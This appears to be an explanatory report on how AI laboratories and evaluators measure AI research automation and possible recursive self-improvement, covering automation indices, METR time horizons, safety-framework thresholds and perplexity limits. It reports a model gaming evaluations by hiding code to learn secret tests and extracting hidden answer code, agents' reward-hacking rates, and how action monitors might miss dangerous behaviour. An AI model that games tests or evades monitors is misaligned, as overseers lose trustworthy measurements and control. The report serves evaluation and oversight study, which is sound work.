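In October, Anthropic published a study of its workforce. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, engineers were making about five times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as six months earlier. Commits can increase without any extra code, because an agent might save 500 lines in five changes where a person would have saved them in one.

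Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. If the reported hours include that waiting, the agents did about 1.2 hours of work for each hour an employee worked.

The study also found that setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. This is one of the more useful figures because it measures work that automation creates, which counts of code leave out.

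### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development comes from what the company calls a prototype index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its tasks are too broad for this purpose, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty that people do at a leading AI laboratory, such as watching a training run for faults. It rated each from 0 to 5:

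| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with look-ups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
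| 5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective" and asked for better methods. It also warned that AI systems might one day improve themselves by doing tasks that no human researcher does, and a list based on human work would miss those tasks.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned it a level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

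In these figures, nearly two-thirds of the work is at level 3, so Claude's share depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between collaborating and leading. If a more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up one level, Claude's share would rise from 26% to about 32%. This sensitivity could also explain part of the jump from under 1% in February, because if many tasks were just below the line, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved many of them over it.

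The share may also depend on how finely the work is divided into tasks. Suppose that every task counts equally and Claude leads 26 out of 100. Splitting ten of those 26 tasks in two would raise its share to 36 out of 110, or 33%, even though nobody worked differently. The index also doesn't show which tasks matter most. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks without making any decisions about which model to train next.

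*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could produce the same index, with outsiders validating the results. Validation needn't be expensive. If independent experts rated a random sample of 400 of the 15,000 tasks, their estimate of the share Claude leads would have a sampling error of about four percentage points. Getting the experts to agree on what counts as leading would be harder.

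### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI based its announcement of an automated research intern on its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate or limit on help, so an outsider would find it difficult to show that OpenAI had missed the target.

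"Research acceleration" reports what looks like rapid change at OpenAI. Until June 2026, the company's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000.

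eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on an experiment nobody needed counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's ratio of six to one to judge which company is more automated, because the companies counted different agents and different people.

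OpenAI considers success rates more useful than counts, though harder to validate. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably over-represents work that is easy to check. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are much shorter than the few days of work in the definition of an intern.

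OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's list, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced. This probably understates their influence on plans, because recommending one experiment over another may take a single sentence, while writing the code for it takes thousands of lines. Anthropic and OpenAI both used Epoch AI's work, but their figures can't be compared because Anthropic rated how independently AI works and OpenAI counted words.

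A regulator that monitors only a company's most advanced model could mistake a shift of research to other models for a collapse. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training workloads it analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

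### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs, which METR measured by hiring programmers and timing them. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR then has models attempt the tasks and estimates their time horizons from the results.

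Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could finish tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could finish tasks that take a person 12 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

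These figures have an advantage over companies' own figures, because one outside body gives models from different companies the same tasks. But a horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week, because most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and a lot of research doesn't.

METR added more open-ended tasks in November to address this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the statement that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

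Cheating is one reason measurements of AI capabilities are uncertain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR said the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

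The way evaluators count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a hundred eight-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. Its 50% time horizon is therefore below eight hours in the first case, above eight hours in the second and at eight hours in the third.

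A measurement standard could settle which rule to use, but it would not account for any cheating that evaluators failed to detect. The terms of access are also a limitation, because METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

Some people think METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests. He found that the horizon on OpenAI's real work, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. In November, Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them met its standard for employees, including the two that led its index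 of AI capabilities.

Naam's comparison also has a weakness. People tend to give better models harder and vaguer tasks, so the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the models improve. METR avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but this makes them less like real work. METR's horizon is probably best read as a measure of what AI can do when somebody has already specified the problem and a way to check the answer.

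### How much faster people think they work

A company can ask its researchers whether AI speeds up research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff at Anthropic, the median answer was a fourfold gain. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of the 246 tasks the developers listed, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

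The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since the developers mostly used models from early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial appeared to finish 18% sooner with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% sooner to 9% later. Newly recruited developers appeared to finish 4% sooner.

METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit of AI, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks AI helped with most were therefore the most likely to be missing. A laboratory running a similar trial today would have the same problem, and would probably have to assign different models to different teams instead of taking AI away.

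The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters for standards. METR assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like the company's. It concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case about the risks of automated research. It also objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

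### METR's estimate for a whole company

METR based its November estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up on more than surveys and counts of code. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw information about training, computing power and unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own benchmark index, METR calculated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but was very unsure of that share.

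The estimate depends on the period used for comparison. METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling would be a return to normal.

People outside Anthropic could not have produced the estimate. thezvi explains that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in its rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain and raised the estimate from 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. A standard that relied on released models would therefore probably detect an acceleration late.

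*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, summarises further limits on Anthropic's use of a capability index to look for acceleration at the frontier. Most benchmarks are too easy for the best models, the choice of benchmarks affects the result, and few of the tests Anthropic uses internally overlap with those that outsiders use. The slope of the index also reflects the research that went into a model, not the help that the model will give to the next one. When Anthropic first saw the slope steepen, it attributed this to advances made by human researchers.

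### Tests of AI doing research

A more direct approach is to give AI a research problem and see what it produces. AI does extremely well when someone supplies the goal and a way to score the results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

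In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

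Results are much less impressive when agents have no score to aim at. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies that used unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, but this kind of test has good validity because the judges knew the problem thoroughly and the agents couldn't have read the answer during training.

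To measure research judgement on a larger scale, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% when it came from the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The change between models is more informative, provided the Claude judge doesn't favour answers that resemble its own.

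### An agent that rewrites itself

None of those tests measures whether an AI system can get better at improving AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents. In their system, one agent rewrites the code of a second agent, which then attempts a set of AI research tasks. If the new version scores better on data it couldn't see while working, the first agent rewrites that version next.

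The design's most useful feature is its fixed budget. Every version could spend the same amount of money on each task, covering both the AI model and the cost of running its code, so a higher score meant a better method rather than more spending.

Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The seven successes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a system trying 99 useless changes would keep about four by luck, according to a calculation by Chen, Zhu and Zheng. Two repeat runs kept only two and four rewrites. In the original run, five of the seven successes came after the twentieth attempt, when luck alone would produce fewer than two, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

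The tests on fresh problems are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. One of these, on weather forecasting, was unlike any of the original tasks. The final agent also did less reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving what the test was meant to measure. On a separate set of programming tasks, its reward hacking rate was 32%, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the agent built by Weco's staff.

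Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent is also better at making improvements, which is the question that matters most for RSI. They had the best agent from the first half of the run do the rewriting and compared it with the agent built by people. Both started from the same code, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the one built by people. They called the result inconclusive and said the extra runs needed to settle it would be prohibitively expensive.

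The experiment also covers only part of what a laboratory does, because the code around the agents' AI models improved while the models themselves stayed the same. Still, this is the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend, and it shows that someone can run one and report a null result.

### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and say that none is enough alone. Some track how much research AI does, while others track whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research and whether people can still oversee the work. For example, if a company were letting AI make more high-stakes decisions while also finding more faults in AI's work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

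The metrics differ a good deal in how much effort they take and in whether outsiders can estimate them:

| Metric | Effort for a company | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Low | Run tests on models they can use |
| Staff surveys | Low | Design the questions |
| Number of researchers | Low | Estimate it from public sources |
| How a company divides its computing power | Low | Make rough estimates from public sources |
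| Share of research spending that goes on capital | Low | Little without company accounts |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Supply time-tracking software |
| AI's use in high-stakes decisions | Moderate | Design surveys |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | Moderate | Little without company records |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its controls | Higher | Little without company records |
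| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | High | Run them on other people's staff, as METR did |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | Highest | Little without company records |

Public estimates tend to cover only total spending. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but only Anthropic can say how much of its computing went to safety research. In September, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. IT之家 reported Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs less computing power than training a model, so the share may understate the effort.

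Anthropic also published figures on oversight. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. That could mean the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of the dangerous things they do. To find out, the company could have testers plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches.

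Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for the metrics that companies are least willing to publish, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. This would make it harder for a company to claim that disclosure helps its rivals. But an industry total could hide one laboratory moving much faster than the rest, so governments would need to see each laboratory's figures.

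### Which measures could support a standard

Against the requirements of validity, repeatability and comparability, the measures do quite differently:

| Measure | Validity as evidence of RSI | Repeatability | Comparability between laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and agent hours | Poor | Good, once people agree what to count | Poor today |
| Anthropic's automation index | Fair for automation, poor for acceleration | Untested with other raters | Possible with shared tasks and raters |
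| METR's time horizon | Fair for work that is easy to check | Weaker when models cheat | Good for models METR can test |
| Staff surveys | Poor | Doubtful | Poor |
| Speed-up on a capability index | Fairly good | Wide margin of error | Requires access to unreleased models |
| Swap test with a fixed budget | Best | Poor unless there are many runs | Possible, but not yet tried |

A reporting standard could use most of these measures now, because a figure can be informative without being a good measure of RSI. Agent hours would be worth collecting if every company left out waiting time and counted the same kinds of staff. Intervention rates would be more useful, since they show how involved people still are. Companies reporting an automation index would need to use the same list of tasks, keep it fixed for long enough to show a trend, and let outsiders rate a random sample. Staff surveys are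 easy enough to include, but they should never be the only evidence of a speed-up.

Such reports would mostly show how automated each laboratory is and how that changes. They could give early warning of fully autonomous RSI, because a laboratory seems unlikely to approach it while its agents still need help with half of their successful day-long tasks. They would show much less about whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

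None of the measures is good enough for a numerical threshold on RSI. If a law required a company to stop once AI had doubled its rate of progress, METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, would leave it unclear whether the company was well below the limit or well above it, and METR had far better access than a regulator normally would. A threshold on the automation index would be easier to apply, but it would encourage companies to say that AI collaborated on work it actually led. A threshold on the time horizon would regulate what a model can do, which may be sensible for other reasons, but a long horizon is not evidence that research is speeding up.

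The swap test is the most promising basis for a future threshold, but its cost is a serious problem. Halving the random error takes four times as many runs, and Srikanth and colleagues could afford only three for each agent, even though they never retrained the AI models that ran the agents. At a leading laboratory, each run might mean training a model. A regulator could ask for the test on small models first, but someone would then have to show that the results hold for large ones.

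## Thresholds already written, and perplexity as a shared yardstick

Developers have written thresholds for self-improvement before having a good way to measure it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

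### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches the High level if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stronger security controls.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research and development. As a sign of this, OpenAI would accept either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

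OpenAI's published figures don't settle whether it has reached High, a level that depends on how good the AI assistant is. By mid-August 2026, its agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, which in hours alone is equivalent to several assistants per person. But people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the framework doesn't specify how much help a good mid-career engineer would need.

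The fivefold test depends on which dates count, though it looks more exact. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full model in December. It announced o3 later that month and released it in April 2025. The generation from o1 to o3 took about 14 weeks from preview to announcement, 19 from full release to full release, or 31 from the first preview to the final release. A fifth of that is about three to six weeks.

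Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. Capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously can go on a separate research list. OpenAI put self-improvement on the tracked list, and 17 months later it still described its efforts to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement as preliminary.

### Whether anyone could test the Critical level

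*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical level is "hardly falsifiable". OpenAI gives no method for judging whether two releases represent equal progress, no test for a superhuman research scientist, and no definition of "several months". Even the best-measured trend is imprecise. Epoch AI's upper estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms improve is about three times its lower one, so a fivefold speed-up lasting only a few months might be hard to distinguish from error.

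The post also argues that the fivefold test would come too late. OpenAI would not have to stop until after six months at five times the 2024 rate, which amounts to 30 months of progress at the old rate. The post rounds this up to about three years. This assumes the speed-up does not rise above fivefold during those six months.

OpenAI could also relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without similar safeguards. It would have to publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

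OpenAI would make that judgement itself, and would also decide whether a model had reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. In its documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks, but none for self-improvement.

The post therefore proposes that an independent body decide, and that a company halt when a model's METR time horizon, at a 50% success rate, passes two months. Two months is about how long a good researcher takes to write a NeurIPS paper without AI. The post acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it expected models to cross it in roughly two years.

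The two-month threshold may now be much closer. If recent models can already finish tasks that take a person a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach two months of work in about 11 months. Testing this would be expensive, because METR would have to pay for five years of skilled work to time three people on each of ten two-month tasks. Models also do best on tasks with answers a computer can check, whereas much of the work behind a NeurIPS paper is deciding what to study. The demand for independent evaluators is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the two-month figure.

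### Anthropic's twofold line

Anthropic chose a lower threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring activity within its own AI development. On this account, the threshold requires these preparations but does not require a halt.

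In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

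In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. After reading her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

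Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which isn't precise enough to show whether the company has passed two. METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't show this either, because its margin of error extends well above and below two.

The answer also depends on what caused the speed-up. Rodriguez describes a threshold that counts only acceleration from AI. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI, and 80% of the 0.9 above the old rate is 0.72, so AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. A company could be roughly at the threshold when counting all its progress but some way below it when counting only AI's contribution.

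Anthropic's redactions make these calculations hard for outsiders to reproduce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in early November that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks.

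Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, also has two levels for this kind of research. One applies when AI makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically. The other applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

A laboratory that tripled its rate of progress for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is fivefold. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the result would depend on whether the company considered a tripling substantial. Companies can apply their own rules honestly and reach different conclusions about the same research, which is a good reason to want a shared measure.

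### Log-perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it learns to predict each token from those before it. At every step it gives a probability to each possible next token, and the more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, the better it has done. For a test text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

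L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on. Perplexity itself is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15.

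OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it keeps out of their training. These are the approximate values in Pachocki's essay, with the perplexity worked out from each:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
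| Model given open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look small, but they come from an average over every token, and most tokens in a computer program are easy to guess. A model that gets much better at the few hard ones may improve its average only slightly.

### The proposed limits

Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative for longer than ordinary benchmarks, which become too easy within a few years. He is particularly worried about what happens when AI starts to do pretraining research. OpenAI began to resolve open mathematical questions one after another once it had a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could see similarly rapid progress as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring research probably would not keep up.

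He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which is becoming less reliable.

On 30 November, in "People must remain in control of the future", OpenAI adopted much of this as company policy. It proposed two principles for shared standards: changing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations.

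A company would have to stop when its model's perplexity reached the first threshold. To continue, it would mainly have to demonstrate monitorability, which is how well people or tools can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

Monitorability is the measure that bears on safety, but nobody can test whether a model can be monitored until it has been trained. Developers can often predict a large model's log-perplexity from smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a limit based on this second measure could apply before the expensive training began.

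Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, which some laws already use as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As algorithms improve, developers can build a more capable model without passing that figure. thezvi quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, as saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and that a limit on computing power alone would miss this.

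Perplexity is a poor measure for applying the principle of limiting AI "relative to people", though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. AI therefore passed human ability on this measure years ago, but the task has little importance in itself, so someone would have to find another way to relate a perplexity score to human intelligence.

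### Comparing scores between companies

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are usually harder to predict because each contains more information. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* against comparing perplexity scores across vocabularies, since a developer can lower perplexity just by changing vocabulary size.

One remedy is to measure uncertainty per byte of text instead of per token. A score in natural logarithms is in units called nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, so

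bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

In an invented example, company A's model scores 0.80 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes. Company B's model scores 0.90 nats per token, but its tokens average 4.8 bytes.

| | Nats per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.289 |
| Company B | 0.90 | 4.8 | 0.271 |

Company A's model has a lower loss per token, but Company B's model predicts the text better. A limit of 0.85 nats per token would therefore require A to stop and allow B to continue.

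Microsoft has shown that companies can compare models directly if they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and OpenAI let it use the test data. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte and use different test data.

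Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenizers but not in training data. A model trained heavily on code will do well on a code test even if it is ordinary at everything else. Pachocki acknowledges this, saying that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of the data OpenAI trained them on.

OpenAI's test is also private, so outsiders cannot check the scores. But if OpenAI published it, other companies' models might learn the answers during training. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new text that covers more than code, and test every company's models on it. The body would need access to the base models (models straight after pretraining), which companies guard closely.

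### What a low score leaves out

Perplexity doesn't reflect most of what developers do to a model after pretraining. Pachocki says chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the measure leaves out at least half of what matters.

On OpenAI's own graph, according to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and OpenAI had learned to train reasoning models in the meantime. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out the following year. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2 and might well have stopped GPT-4.5.

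The business news site PYMNTS mentions another objection, from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. Perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8. The second is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The second model is more accurate but has a worse log-perplexity, 0.70 compared with 0.50, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

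Nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor, either. No model can predict every token, because people could have written the same program in many ways. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but less than a quarter if the floor is 0.40. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to slow as models approach the floor, with each small gain corresponding to a larger leap in intelligence. Lowering the limit in equal steps could therefore allow increasingly large gains in what models can do.

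Goodhart's law applies here too, because a company near a binding limit would want a worse score. It could leave much of the code out of its pretraining data and teach the model to program at a later stage. The base model would then score poorly on a test made of code, while the finished model might be just as good at programming. A standard would need rules about which version of a model to test, but Pachocki himself says new methods can blur the distinction between stages of training.

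### The sharp fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This could easily look like the beginning of recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gives a fuller version of this explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The commenter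 doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

The older scores give this account some support. OpenAI's score fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart, and then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So the long flat stretch may be as unusual as the recent fall, and the sevenfold figure depends partly on including that stretch.

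Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, worries that the shape of the graph may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data. OpenAI may also not have corrected for the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If so, and if the new tokens were longer, later models would look worse than they were. This could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it would not explain a fall in 2026.

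Anthropic's progress also sped up, apparently for different reasons. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and METR thought AI's help with research explained most of it. The two companies used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that no one can tell from a progress curve alone whether AI is improving itself.

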